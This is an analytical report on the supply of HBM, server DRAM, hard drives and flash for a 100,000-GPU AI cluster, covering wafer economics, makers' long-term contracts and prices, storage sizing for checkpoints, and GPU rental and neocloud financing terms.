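With 98 percent success per layer, the total is about 38,000 wafers. Both the die yield and the number of dies per wafer are assumptions, and the real total may be lower because HBM4 is probably denser than HBM3. Even so, the memory seems to need about twice as many wafers as the roughly 16,000 that TSMC processes for the logic. The 800,000 base dies come from separate wafers.

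According to S&P Global, Micron says that HBM takes more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that the ratio rises with each generation. Chiam and colleagues expected the ratio to approach four with HBM4.

Part of the reason is that TSVs take up space. Patel and colleagues compare HBM3 with an ordinary DDR4 memory chip, both from SK hynix. The DDR4 chip stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, 85 percent more than the HBM3. That difference in density alone would give a ratio of 1.85. For the ratio to reach 3, HBM's overall yield would have to be about 62 percent of ordinary DRAM's. Stacking losses of 11 to 22 percent explain some of that gap. The rest must come from dies that fail on the wafer, which fits Patel and colleagues' view that most of the trouble lies there.

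### How HBM takes capacity from server memory

Suppose HBM takes three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM, and a maker moves 10 of its 100 wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. Those 10 wafers now yield only as many bits as 3.3 wafers of ordinary DRAM, so the maker's total output of bits falls by nearly 7 percent. SK hynix told investors in October 2025 that the priority given to HBM was "creating constraints in the supply of general-purpose memory chips", according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025).

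Chiam and colleagues' estimates imply that HBM made up about 9 percent of DRAM demand in 2026, measured in bits. Because each bit of HBM needs three to four times as much wafer capacity as a bit of other DRAM, HBM would take 22 to 28 percent of the wafers.

This affects the same buyer twice, because a cluster also needs server memory, and every wafer that a memory maker switches to HBM for the GPUs is one fewer for the CPUs in the same racks. Each Vera CPU can have 1,536 GB, three times as much as the previous model, and the 1,389 racks can hold up to 75 petabytes. On the same assumptions, that would take another 22,000 to 30,000 wafers.

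For part of this year, the makers had little reason to switch production from ordinary DRAM to HBM. In March, Chiam and colleagues found that ordinary DRAM earned about as much as HBM, or more, because its price had risen after customers agreed their HBM prices. They predicted that accelerator vendors would have to pay more in the next round of contracts, and this seems to have happened. Micron told investors in September that its HBM prices for 2027 were up sharply. SK hynix also expects the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM to narrow now that it has agreed next year's prices, according to *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"* (박, 2026). Higher HBM prices will help Nvidia get its stacks but may leave less capacity for server memory.

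Weak sales of phones and computers won't free enough wafers to end the HBM shortage. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 percent fall in consumer shipments would free 7 percent of the world's DRAM, equal in bits to nearly 80 percent of this year's HBM demand. But HBM needs three to four times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, so the freed wafers would cover only 20 to 27 percent of that demand. They forecast a smaller fall in shipments, of 10 to 15 percent.

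### What "sold out" means at each maker

All three makers told investors in September or October that customers had already claimed much or all of their 2027 output, but they measure this differently. Samsung's figures come from Kwon (권, 2026), *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*, Micron's from Wallstreetcn's report of its September call, and SK hynix's mainly from Dong.

| Maker | HBM for 2027 | Memory as a whole |
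|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Volumes and prices agreed with main customers | Signed agreements cover more than 50% of capacity in 2027 and 2028 |
| Samsung | Sold out, with customers asking for more | Aims to have 60 to 70% of 2030 capacity under long-term contract |
| Micron | Mostly under contract | Customers have committed to more than 75% of 2027 output |

SK hynix also says its DRAM and HBM are "effectively sold out" until 2029. This includes quantities still under negotiation, which the company thinks are very likely to become orders. A new customer might therefore get some ordinary DRAM from SK hynix or Micron, but very little HBM for 2027.

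SK hynix says customers are asking for more than twice as much as it can supply. Buyers who expect only a partial delivery have a reason to exaggerate their orders, as they do with Nvidia, so the true shortage may be smaller. But early evidence from the server-memory market suggests that much of the demand is real. The market researcher TrendForce found that when some cloud companies reduced their orders for the fourth quarter of 2026, others quickly took up the supply, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026).

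Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites unnamed industry sources who said that supply from the leading makers would shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. This is hard to reconcile with SK hynix's forecast that its own DRAM shipments would grow by about 25 percent in the fourth quarter. The sources were most likely describing the supply left for smaller buyers. Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, had reported in September that the growing number of long-term agreements would make the imbalance worse. A buyer without such an agreement could plausibly face a cut of that size even while total output rises.

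### Shorter stacks

Accelerator vendors have begun to put less memory in each accelerator. SK hynix confirms that some customers are moving from 12-layer to 8-layer stacks so that they can build more accelerators. Nvidia is reportedly one of them and plans to use both.

The 9.6 million memory dies in 100,000 Rubin GPUs would fill 1.2 million 8-layer stacks, enough for 150,000 GPUs with 192 GB each instead of 288 GB. Shorter stacks have better yields, which would raise the number of GPUs to about 156,000. The vendor would need about 50% more base dies, as well as logic dies and packaging for the extra GPUs.

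A later generation can recover some of the lost capacity. If each die held 4 GB instead of 3, an 8-layer stack would hold 32 GB, only a ninth less than today's 12-layer stack. SK hynix makes a similar point about HBM4E and says the change has not altered its view of demand.

A buyer of 100,000 GPUs should therefore specify the amount and speed of the memory in the contract. A GPU with 192 GB can do as much arithmetic as one with 288 GB, but it can't hold as large a model or serve as many long conversations.

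### Contract prices

Large customers negotiate contract prices for DRAM with the makers, usually every quarter. Smaller firms and traders also buy on the spot market, where prices change daily. HBM is sold almost entirely by contract because each accelerator vendor has to qualify it first.

SK hynix's average DRAM price rose by almost 30 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after a similar rise in the second. The increases are now slowing. TrendForce expects contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). On 18 November it forecast that prices would rise in 2027 by 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter, 3 to 8 percent in the second and 0 to 5 percent in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth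 Quarter* (2026). A week later TrendForce said prices could be flat in the second half. In that case, server memory would cost 8 to 19 percent more by the middle of 2027 than it does now and then stay at that price.

TrendForce forecasts that HBM4 will cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. At that price, the memory would cost $6,900 to $12,700 for each Rubin, and $690 million to $1.27 billion for 100,000 of them. Bernstein's $9.1 million price for a rack uses a higher forecast of $53 per gigabyte, or about $6.60 per gigabit. If TrendForce is right, Bernstein's rack price is $190,000 to $600,000 too high.

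The makers' profits show how far prices have risen above costs. SK hynix (2026) reported an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion in the third quarter, a margin of 80 percent. Samsung's chip division made 106.5 trillion won on revenue of 147.1 trillion, or 72 percent, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). Micron's gross margin, which is calculated before deducting research and overheads, reached 87 percent, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026).

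One widely quoted forecast probably exaggerates what this means for buyers. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and NAND would account for 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. By Bernstein's figures, memory and storage make up about a third of the cost of a Vera Rubin rack and a quarter of that of the whole site. Cloud companies also buy ordinary servers, which contain proportionally more memory, but they would have to spend an implausibly large share of their budgets on them to reach 68 percent. TrendForce has since lowered its forecast of the memory makers' 2027 revenue.

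### When new factories will help

SK hynix expects its M15X plant in Cheongju, which makes HBM4, to reach full capacity by the end of 2026. It will start production at the first of its new Yongin factories in 2027. Micron plans to spend about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year and more in the second, with most of the increase going on buildings. That spending is meant to relieve the shortage in 2028 and later.

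New factories take a long time to complete. In June remarks to investors, reproduced by the trading platform Moomoo, Micron attributed this to long construction times, a lack of skilled tradespeople, permits and the need for more electricity. Makers used to get much of their growth by shrinking the circuits on existing wafers, but each new process now adds fewer bits than the last.

Newer products will also take up some of the new capacity because they need more of it. Samsung says that dies for HBM4E and its successor, HBM5, will be larger and need more layers of wiring. SK hynix told investors that "more fabs" would not necessarily mean more supply. It expects the DRAM market to grow by about 25 percent in volume in 2027, roughly as much as this year. If HBM went from needing three times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same output to needing four times as many, a line dedicated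 to HBM would need a third more wafers to maintain its output.

Samsung expects the shortage to continue in 2028. SK hynix thinks it will last until 2030 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Both companies benefit when customers believe these forecasts, because a buyer who fears years of scarcity is more willing to sign a long contract.

### Five-year contracts and deposits

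Memory makers used to agree most of their sales a quarter or a year ahead. They now ask their largest customers for long-term agreements, typically for five years. SK hynix has signed 14 of these and Samsung 10, with another 10 under negotiation. The customers include phone, car and network equipment companies as well as cloud providers.

Micron has disclosed the most about its terms. Fortune (2026) describes Micron's first 16 agreements as take-or-pay contracts with binding volumes, running from 2026 to 2030. By September Micron had 26 agreements, at least one of which extends to 2031.

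| Micron's long-term agreements | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number signed | 16 | 26 |
| Minimum revenue | $100 billion | about $150 billion |
| Deposits and other financial commitments from customers | $22 billion | $32 billion |

In June about $18 billion of the customers' commitments was in cash and the other $4 billion was in letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay. S&P Global (2026) adds that Micron can use the deposits as it likes. The commitments were about a fifth of the guaranteed revenue in both months, so an organisation that promised to buy $1 billion of memory might have to put up around $210 million. Established cloud companies can easily afford that, but a start-up or a public body with an annual budget may not.

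SK hynix also takes deposits, and it sets prices within a band whose limits it hasn't published. If the band were $10 to $15 per gigabyte, a customer would pay $15 when the market price rose to $20 and $10 when it fell to $6. The band limits the risk for both sides, but a customer who agrees to it near the top of the market will probably have to accept a high floor.

OpenAI has also tried to secure memory for itself. In October 2025 it signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK hynix for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. At the rates calculated above, one month's supply at that maximum would provide the HBM and server memory for about 14 clusters of 100,000 Rubins. The letters are not orders, so the figure reflects what OpenAI hoped to need more than what it has reserved.

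### Why a buyer can't simply supply its own HBM

Nvidia buys the HBM for its GPUs from the memory makers, and the eventual owner of the cluster has no part in the purchase. The owner also cannot add HBM later, because the stacks are sealed into the package with the processor.

Suppose an organisation bought 80,000 HBM4 stacks, enough for 10,000 Rubins. Nvidia would accept them only if they matched a version it had already qualified. The organisation would also need 10,000 sets of logic dies and a place on a packaging line, both of which Nvidia controls. If HBM is the scarcest part, Nvidia might welcome the offer, but it would not have to give the organisation the resulting GPUs unless they had agreed on that in advance. A memory maker with 80,000 stacks to spare could just as easily sell them to Nvidia.

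A company that designs its own accelerator is in a better position. According to Patel and colleagues, Amazon saves money by buying HBM itself rather than through its design partners. It can do this because it decides what goes into its Trainium accelerators.

US rules ban sales of loose HBM stacks to China, but in 2025 Patel and colleagues described a network that got round the ban by shipping HBM there inside simple chip packages, from which Chinese companies removed it to reuse in their own accelerators. This does not increase the total supply of HBM.

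Ordinary server memory is easier to buy separately. A cluster needs CPU servers to prepare data and run storage, and its owner can sign a contract for their DRAM with a memory maker or a distributor. This can prevent a delay at the end of the project, when the GPUs have arrived but the CPU servers have not. Nvidia decides how much memory to offer in the Vera Rubin racks, so the buyer again depends on Nvidia's contracts for that memory.

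### A permanent shortage or another boom

Booms in the memory industry have often ended in gluts. High prices lead all the makers to build factories, which open together a few years later, when demand may have weakened. By then the makers have spent most of the money, so each keeps producing as long as the price covers its running costs, and prices collapse. SK hynix lost 1.8 trillion won in the third quarter of 2023 and made a profit of 7 trillion won a year later, according to Reuters' *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix posts record profit*. Its latest quarterly profit was almost twelve times that.

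SK hynix argues that this time is different because AI demand will keep growing and long-term contracts give it a much better idea of future sales. Kwon and Park report that, to avoid overbuilding, the company will put up the shells of its new factories early but open the cleanrooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, agrees that the old pattern is giving way to a business based on contracts, but qualifies this with "for now".

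SK hynix's history is a reason for that caution. In 2025 it said that its HBM had been sold out since 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). Yet it made heavy losses in 2023, so strong HBM demand did not protect it from a glut of ordinary memory. HBM is a larger part of its business today, but ordinary DRAM still accounts for most of the bits it sells.

The contracts may also protect the makers less than they appear to. Micron expects to sell $61.5 billion of memory in the current quarter. At that rate, its guaranteed minimum of $150 billion equals about seven months of sales, spread over more than four years. Micron expects these agreements to bring in at least 35 percent of its revenue up to 2030, far more than the minimum. Much of that expected revenue therefore depends on prices staying high.

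In its main forecast, TrendForce now expects the first general fall in DRAM contract prices in the first quarter of 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). It has also prepared a more pessimistic forecast. 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) reports that suppliers have been reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028 since the start of the fourth quarter. They worry that US policy could slow the construction of data centres and that Nvidia might give neoclouds less financial help. Goldman Sachs thinks 2027 may be the tightest year for DRAM in fifteen years, but it is also cautious about 2028 and has sharply cut its target prices for Samsung's and SK hynix's shares.

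Prices could fall without a return to the conditions of 2023. With an operating margin of 80 percent, SK hynix would still keep 60 percent of its revenue as operating profit if its average price halved and its costs stayed the same. It would lose money only if the price fell by more than 80 percent. Memory could therefore become much cheaper in 2028 while the makers still sold everything they produced, in which case SK hynix would be partly right about the shortage.

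The case for a severe shortage throughout 2027 is strong, because TrendForce, Goldman Sachs and the memory makers all expect one and few new factories can open in time. The case for a shortage in 2029 and 2030 rests mainly on forecasts by companies that are selling five-year contracts. An organisation that signs one of these contracts this winter may buy through a year of real scarcity and then pay a floor price above the market price for several years. It should push for a shorter term or a low floor, though it may well have to accept less volume to get either.

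## Nearline hard drives and flash storage

HBM comes built into the GPU, but a buyer has to obtain most of a cluster's storage separately. Western Digital and Seagate have promised most of their high-capacity hard drives to large cloud companies a year or more ahead, and flash, the usual substitute, is also in short supply. But a cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs only about as much hard-drive capacity as the makers ship in five hours, and it can start training with much less.

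### Which data goes where

Training begins with raw data, such as web pages, books, images and video. Developers filter it, remove duplicates and convert it into the format used for training. They keep the raw version so they can process it again when their filters improve. During training they also save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and collect logs, test results and large amounts of model-generated text.

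The GPUs read the processed data in random order, which suits flash. A hard drive has to move its head for each random read and manages roughly a hundred such moves a second, while a solid-state drive can fetch hundreds of thousands of separate pieces in that time. The newest checkpoints also belong on flash, because the cluster writes them often and may need to reload them quickly. Raw data, older checkpoints and logs can go on nearline drives, because slightly slower reads are acceptable for them.

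Price is the main reason for using both hard drives and flash. Flash costs about 20 times as much per terabyte, according to figures from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei cited in Evertiq's *Toshiba to double HDD capacity for AI data centres* (2026). Irving Tan, Western Digital's chief executive, told investors in August that hard drives hold about 80 percent of the data at hyperscalers, according to Wallstreetcn.

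### Saving a copy of the model

A checkpoint has to hold everything needed to resume training. With a common training method, that comes to 14 bytes for each parameter, or weight. The working copy of the parameter takes 2 bytes, and a more precise copy and two running averages take 4 bytes each. Leading developers rarely publish the size of their models, so this example assumes 2 trillion parameters:

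*2 trillion parameters × 14 bytes = 28 terabytes per checkpoint*

How often a training job should save a checkpoint depends on how often the cluster fails. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 GPUs. If Rubins fail as often, a single job on 100,000 of them would stop about 47 times a day, or every half hour. Each failure destroys the work done since the last checkpoint, which on average is half the time between checkpoints. That lost time can be valued using the cluster's depreciation, which is $3.1 billion a year, or $8.5 million a day.

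| Time between checkpoints | Work lost per day | Cost per day | Write speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | about 4 hours | $1.4 million | 47 GB/s |
| 5 minutes | about 2 hours | $0.7 million | 93 GB/s |
| 1 minute | 24 minutes | $0.14 million | 467 GB/s |

These figures leave out restart time. They also assume that training pauses only briefly while the GPUs copy their data into server memory, and the servers then write it to storage in the background. The write must finish before the next checkpoint begins, which gives the speeds in the last column.

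Fewer than 100 solid-state drives, each writing about 5 GB/s, could write this checkpoint every minute. The same job would take nearly 1,900 hard drives, which write about 0.25 GB/s each. Meta's storage for Llama 3 could sustain 2 TB/s, enough to write it in 14 seconds. Fast storage is therefore well worth buying, but a cluster doesn't need much of it for checkpoints.

### How much storage 100,000 GPUs need

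Meta's Llama 3 system used about 16,000 GPUs and had 240 petabytes of storage, all of it on servers with solid-state drives. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have 1,500 petabytes if storage grew in proportion to the number of GPUs. But a training set does not grow just because there are more GPUs, so 240 petabytes is a reasonable lower estimate for a cluster of that size and 1,500 a reasonable upper one.

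The estimate below falls between the two. The checkpoint rows are based on the example above, with one copy a minute, and the other rows are assumptions for a developer that works with a lot of images and video.

| Data | Flash | Nearline |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | | 500 PB |
| Processed training data | 100 PB | |
| Checkpoints from the last hour | 1.7 PB | |
| One checkpoint an hour, kept for 90 days | | 60 PB |
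| Working space for current experiments | 110 PB | |
| Logs, model outputs and finished experiments | | 140 PB |
| Total | about 210 PB | 700 PB |
| Total with 40% extra to survive drive failures | about 300 PB | about 1,000 PB |

A thousand petabytes is one exabyte, or 25,000 drives of 40 terabytes each. A developer that trains only on text would need far less. If each token takes 4 bytes, 50 trillion tokens take up 200 terabytes.

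### Why the makers add terabytes instead of drives

Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba make nearly all of the world's hard drives. A drive's capacity is its number of disks multiplied by the amount of data each can hold. Seagate puts ten disks in a drive, so moving from 4 to 5 terabytes per disk raises the drive's capacity from 40 to 50 terabytes. The factory then ships 25 percent more storage with the same number of drives. Customers also like higher-capacity drives because they take up no more space in the data centre.

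The two largest makers rely on this method almost entirely. According to Wallstreetcn's account of Seagate's October investor call, the company expects the method to increase the nearline capacity it ships by about 25 percent a year while capital spending stays at 4 to 6 percent of revenue. Western Digital will spend a slightly larger share of its revenue over the next two years, but the money will go to recording heads, disks and automation, and the company has promised not to add capacity to make more drives.

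Most of the gain now depends on heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), in which a tiny laser heats a spot on the disk so that the head can write a smaller bit there. HAMR drives take longer to make, so Seagate is adding tools just to keep its drive output steady. Customers also have to qualify each new model before they will buy it in volume, so a delay in qualification holds back the supply of storage even if the factory is running well. *Western Digital Earnings* (Compton, 2026) notes that two hyperscalers will finish qualifying Western Digital's first HAMR drives in early 2027, a quarter later than the company first promised. Seagate plans to start qualification in late 2027 for drives of more than 50 terabytes.

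Dave Mosley, Seagate's chief executive, told investors that adding meaningful hard-drive capacity requires heavy investment in research and technology, not just a few more machines. He is probably right about the heads and disks, which few companies can make. But Toshiba intends to double its 2025 capacity for data-centre drives by the end of its 2027 financial year by spending about ¥60 billion ($380 million) on its plant in the Philippines. Seagate, which had almost $1.5 billion of free cash flow in the latest quarter, could afford a similar expansion but has decided against one, preferring to return 75 percent of its free cash flow to shareholders.

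That choice makes sense for Seagate, because its gross margin is above 57 percent and a larger factory could leave it with a glut if demand fell. For buyers, it means high prices will bring only a modest increase in supply. Toshiba has just over 10 percent of the market by capacity, so doubling its output would raise world supply by roughly a tenth.

*Hard Drive Shortage 2026* (Protasov, 2026) cites a June estimate by Morgan Stanley that demand for hard drives will grow by 40 to 50 percent a year and supply by 30 to 35 percent, with the shortage lasting until at least 2028. If supply and demand started equal and each grew at the midpoint of its range, supply would cover 84 percent of demand after two years.

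### How far ahead the drives are sold

By October 2025, Seagate had largely committed its production of high-capacity drives through the end of 2026, according to its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Its commitments now extend more than a year further.

| Date | Western Digital | Seagate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | "Pretty much sold out" for 2026, with two customers signed for 2027 and one for 2028 | Fully allocated for 2026 |
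| July and August 2026 | Discussing agreements that run to 2031 | Most nearline capacity "allocated into calendar 2028" |
| October 2026 | A good view of its top seven customers' demand to 2030 or 2031 | Most nearline capacity still allocated into 2028, with some agreements to 2030 |

Seagate's wording in July could mean that its drives are sold out until January 2028 or until December of that year. Shilov (2026), in *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027*, took the longer reading and reported that most drives were sold out through 2028. A buyer should ask Seagate which quarter it means.

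The commitments also differ in strength. In January Western Digital had firm purchase orders from its seven largest customers for 2026. Its long-term agreements for later years set both volume in exabytes and price, according to Tan in Tom's Hardware's *Western Digital is already sold out of hard drives*. The "visibility" to 2031 that he described in October is weaker than either, because it rests on customers' plans as well as contracts. Seagate has fixed the models and prices for its 2027 deliveries but will only begin to settle those for 2028 over the next few quarters.

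Some capacity is still for sale. Compton reports that Western Digital's agreements cover less than its full output and that it sells some of the rest at spot prices. In January Seagate's finance chief said it would sell any extra production on the open market, according to heise's *WD and Seagate confirm*. Wallstreetcn reported that by July customers were offering more than the contract price for such extra capacity. In October Mosley said customers had already booked everything Seagate could make beyond its plan.

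Western Digital shipped 248 exabytes in the quarter to early October, and Seagate shipped 198 exabytes of nearline drives to data centres. The cluster would need one exabyte, about half a percent of either figure. A new buyer has a fair chance of finding that much if it will pay above the contract price and accept several deliveries, especially as Tan says that national clouds, neoclouds and AI laboratories have begun to buy directly from Western Digital.

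Figures for the wait are older and less certain. In September 2025 TrendForce found that lead times for nearline drives had grown from a few weeks to more than 52 weeks. Other press reports gave a figure of two years, but Protasov could not trace it to whoever had measured it. Western Digital switched from air to sea freight that month, which added 6 to 10 weeks. A planner without an agreement should therefore allow at least a year for new drives and look for ways to shorten the wait.

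### Prices and second-hand drives

Western Digital's average price per terabyte rose by 28 percent in the year to its latest quarter, and the exabytes it shipped rose by 22 percent, according to Wallstreetcn. Together these increases account for its 55 percent revenue growth. Revenue divided by capacity shipped averages about $18 per terabyte at Western Digital and $19 at Seagate. Buyers without agreements pay more. Protasov, whose company sells refurbished drives and so has a commercial interest in the subject, collected the other prices below in late summer.

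| Source of drives | Price per terabyte | One exabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two makers' sales | $18 to $19 | about $18 million |
| Used drives that the maker has tested and recertified | $24 to $31 | $24 million to $31 million |
| New 24 TB drive on Amazon | $28 | $28 million |
| Price index for 30 TB drives, from the storage company VDURA | $41 | $41 million |

Second-hand hard drives are no longer a bargain. One American reseller charged $299 for a recertified 24-terabyte Seagate drive in August 2025 and $699 a year later, when it was out of stock. On Amazon, used drives of that size cost slightly more than new ones.

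These drives are reliable enough for data that the owner stores redundantly. Protasov cites the backup company Backblaze, which runs more than 340,000 drives and reports a lifetime average failure rate of 1.39 percent a year. At that rate, a nearline tier of 25,000 drives would lose about one a day, which the 40 percent of extra capacity can easily absorb.

Quantity is the bigger problem. Protasov's company had 35 drives of 12 terabytes and three of 16 terabytes in stock, and nothing larger. Storing an exabyte would take more than 83,000 of the 12-terabyte drives, plus servers to hold them. A buyer could probably gather a few petabytes from resellers while waiting for new drives, but not an exabyte. Some public bodies can't buy this way because their purchasing rules require new equipment with the maker's full warranty.

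### Flash as a substitute

Hyperscalers that could not get enough hard drives have turned to flash for some of their bulk data, mostly QLC (quad-level cell) flash. QLC stores four bits in each memory cell, which makes it cheaper than other flash, but it writes more slowly and wears out sooner. These orders have spread the shortage from hard drives to solid-state drives. heise found that by early 2026 many small consumer models in Germany cost about 50 percent more than in summer 2025, and that brands without their own flash factories had doubled or tripled some prices. TrendForce expected the flash market to stay tight throughout 2026, according to Evertiq.

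Flash and DRAM factories use different equipment, so a maker can't quickly convert one into the other. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make both and have to decide which to expand. HBM has recently been a very attractive investment, which leaves less money for flash even though HBM lines don't take wafers from it directly.

Replacing the entire nearline tier with flash would be expensive but could be worthwhile. At 20 times Western Digital's average hard drive price, flash costs about $360 per terabyte. In VDURA's index, flash costs 18.6 times as much as hard drives, or about $750 per terabyte. An exabyte of flash would therefore cost $360 million to $750 million, compared with $18 million to $41 million for hard drives. The difference equals roughly 40 to 84 days of depreciation on the cluster. If the GPUs would otherwise stand idle for three months, buying flash would cost less than waiting,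 provided that an exabyte of it is available.

Flash makers also want protection against the next fall in prices. In SK hynix's long-term agreements, the bottom of the price band sets a floor. If a buyer commits to 100 petabytes of flash a year with a floor of $300 per terabyte, and the market price then falls to $200, the buyer pays $30 million a year for flash worth $20 million. Such a fall could well happen, since GeekRadar's report on TrendForce's forecasts suggests flash may get cheaper a year before DRAM does.

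Such a clause could eliminate the whole profit of a storage company that has to resell the flash. For the cluster's owner, $10 million is a little more than one day's depreciation. The owner should accept the floor if that secures delivery, and bargain over the length of the agreement instead. The same reasoning applies to hard drives, where Western Digital's management has said price rises could slow after three or four more quarters.

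### How long storage can delay a cluster

Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to obtaining drives for this cluster. All the drives would cost about $125 million to $270 million, depending on which prices the buyer pays. That is around 1 percent of the $18.5 billion for the whole site, although the servers that hold the drives would add to it.

The cluster can also start before most of its storage arrives. It can train a model with a tenth of its drives, whereas a GPU can't leave the packaging plant until it has all eight of its HBM stacks. For a text-only run, the training data takes 0.2 petabytes, an hour of checkpoints takes 1.7 petabytes, and a week of hourly copies takes 4.7 petabytes. With redundancy, the total is about 9 petabytes, less than 1 percent of the full design. The developer could put all of this on flash and add hard drives as they arrive.

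A developer that needs large amounts of video has fewer workarounds. It can leave the raw files with a cloud provider, process them there and move only the finished training set. Copying 100 petabytes over a connection of 400 gigabits a second takes about 23 days, so the transfer has to begin well before the GPUs are ready. The developer can also share storage with an existing supercomputing centre if the connection is fast enough. Both options make it depend on someone else's storage, which may be unacceptable for confidential government data.

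With this kind of planning, a storage shortage should delay a large cluster by a few weeks at most. The delay could reach a year if the buyer orders the drives last, insists on new ones and has nowhere to keep the data in the meantime. Public bodies are the most likely to face this longer delay, because they often buy storage through a separate tender after choosing the GPUs.

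## Renting a large cluster and who carries the financial risk

A developer that rents a cluster pays to use chips, memory, storage and a building that someone else provides. Even the richest AI companies do this. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The companies that granted those leases borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay.

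### Hyperscalers, neoclouds and AI companies with spare chips

Hyperscalers are the safest providers to rent from because they can pay for construction from their own profits. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $276.2 billion, but Sean notes that Anthropic pays only as they deliver the capacity, so the hyperscalers cover the construction costs until then. Neoclouds are usually more willing to serve smaller customers, but most have to borrow heavily.

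A third source is an AI company that has more chips than it needs. SpaceX, whose AI unit develops the Grok models, rents out part of its Colossus data centres in Memphis. The unit had a quarterly operating loss of $2.469 billion before the rent began (The Deep Dive, *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*). By late November 2026, SpaceX was earning more than half its revenue from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). Elon Musk has warned that renting out computing power might be more profitable than developing new AI.

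### Terms and prices in 2026

Large rentals most commonly run for five years on a take-or-pay basis, meaning the renter pays whether or not it uses the GPUs. Providers like this because they pay for the GPUs at the start, and the chips lose value as better ones appear. A five-year contract covers most of a GPU's useful life, so the renter bears the risk that demand or prices will fall.

A rental often starts months or years after signing, so a renter should have the right to leave if the capacity is late. Google had this right when it agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX. It could cancel or take fewer if SpaceX did not deliver them by 30 September, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*.

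The service level sets how often the cluster must work and what the provider owes if it does not. A promise of 99 percent availability allows about seven hours of downtime a month. The provider usually compensates the developer with a credit against the rent, which is worth much less than a lost week of training.

*Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) is the best guide to rental prices. In July it put the rent for a GB300, a GPU of the Blackwell generation, at $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract and about $4.00 on a six-year contract. If the five-year rate is also $4.00, renting 100,000 of these GPUs costs $5.9 billion for one year or $17.5 billion for five. A developer that needs the cluster for less than three years would spend less on one-year contracts, provided it can renew at the same price and could not sublet the unused years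 of a five-year contract.

One-year contracts may be hard to find. Nishball and colleagues knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered them, and some of those wanted up to the full contract value in advance. Start-ups were accepting longer terms, fewer GPUs or later dates than they wanted. Companies that run finished models for others refused to sign for more than a year, preferring to go without. Rents have fallen since, so a renter this winter may get easier terms, at least for Blackwell GPUs.

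### How a neocloud borrows against a rental contract

A new neocloud needs money, a customer and a data centre, and each is hard to get without the other two. Lenders want a signed customer, customers want proof that the neocloud can pay deposits on the equipment, and data-centre owners want both. A long contract with a creditworthy customer solves much of this problem, because the lender can rely on the customer's credit instead of the neocloud's. CoreWeave paid 5.9 percent on part of an $8.5 billion loan that Meta backed, while its unsecured bonds yielded about 10 percent.

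Nishball and colleagues say lenders typically advance 70 to 80 percent of the GPUs' value and want the cash left after running costs to be at least 1.3 times the interest and repayments due.

Suppose a neocloud installs 10,000 GB300s in a rented data centre at an assumed $60,000 each, including networking and storage, for a total of $600 million. A lender advances 75 percent of this against a five-year contract and nothing against a one-year contract. The rents are those given above.

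| Contract | Total rent | Paid in advance | Loan | Cash the neocloud must find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years, no prepayment | $1,752m | $0 | $450m | $150m |
| Five years, 5% prepayment | $1,752m | $88m | $450m | $62m |
| One year, no prepayment | $591m | $0 | $0 | $600m |
| One year, 50% prepayment | $591m | $296m | $0 | $304m |
| One year, 100% prepayment | $591m | $591m | $0 | $9m |

If the customer prepays in full, the neocloud spends almost none of its own money on the cluster, though it still has to pay for a year's electricity and data-centre rent. The prepayment is in effect an interest-free loan. If the neocloud fails before the GPUs are running, the customer could lose most of that money, so it should ask for either a claim on the equipment or an arrangement that keeps the payment in escrow until delivery.

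The five-year contract easily supports its loan. The rent is $350 million a year before running costs. Repaying the $450 million loan in equal instalments at 5.9 percent interest costs about $107 million a year, and the lender wants about 1.3 times that, or $139 million a year, to be left after running costs.

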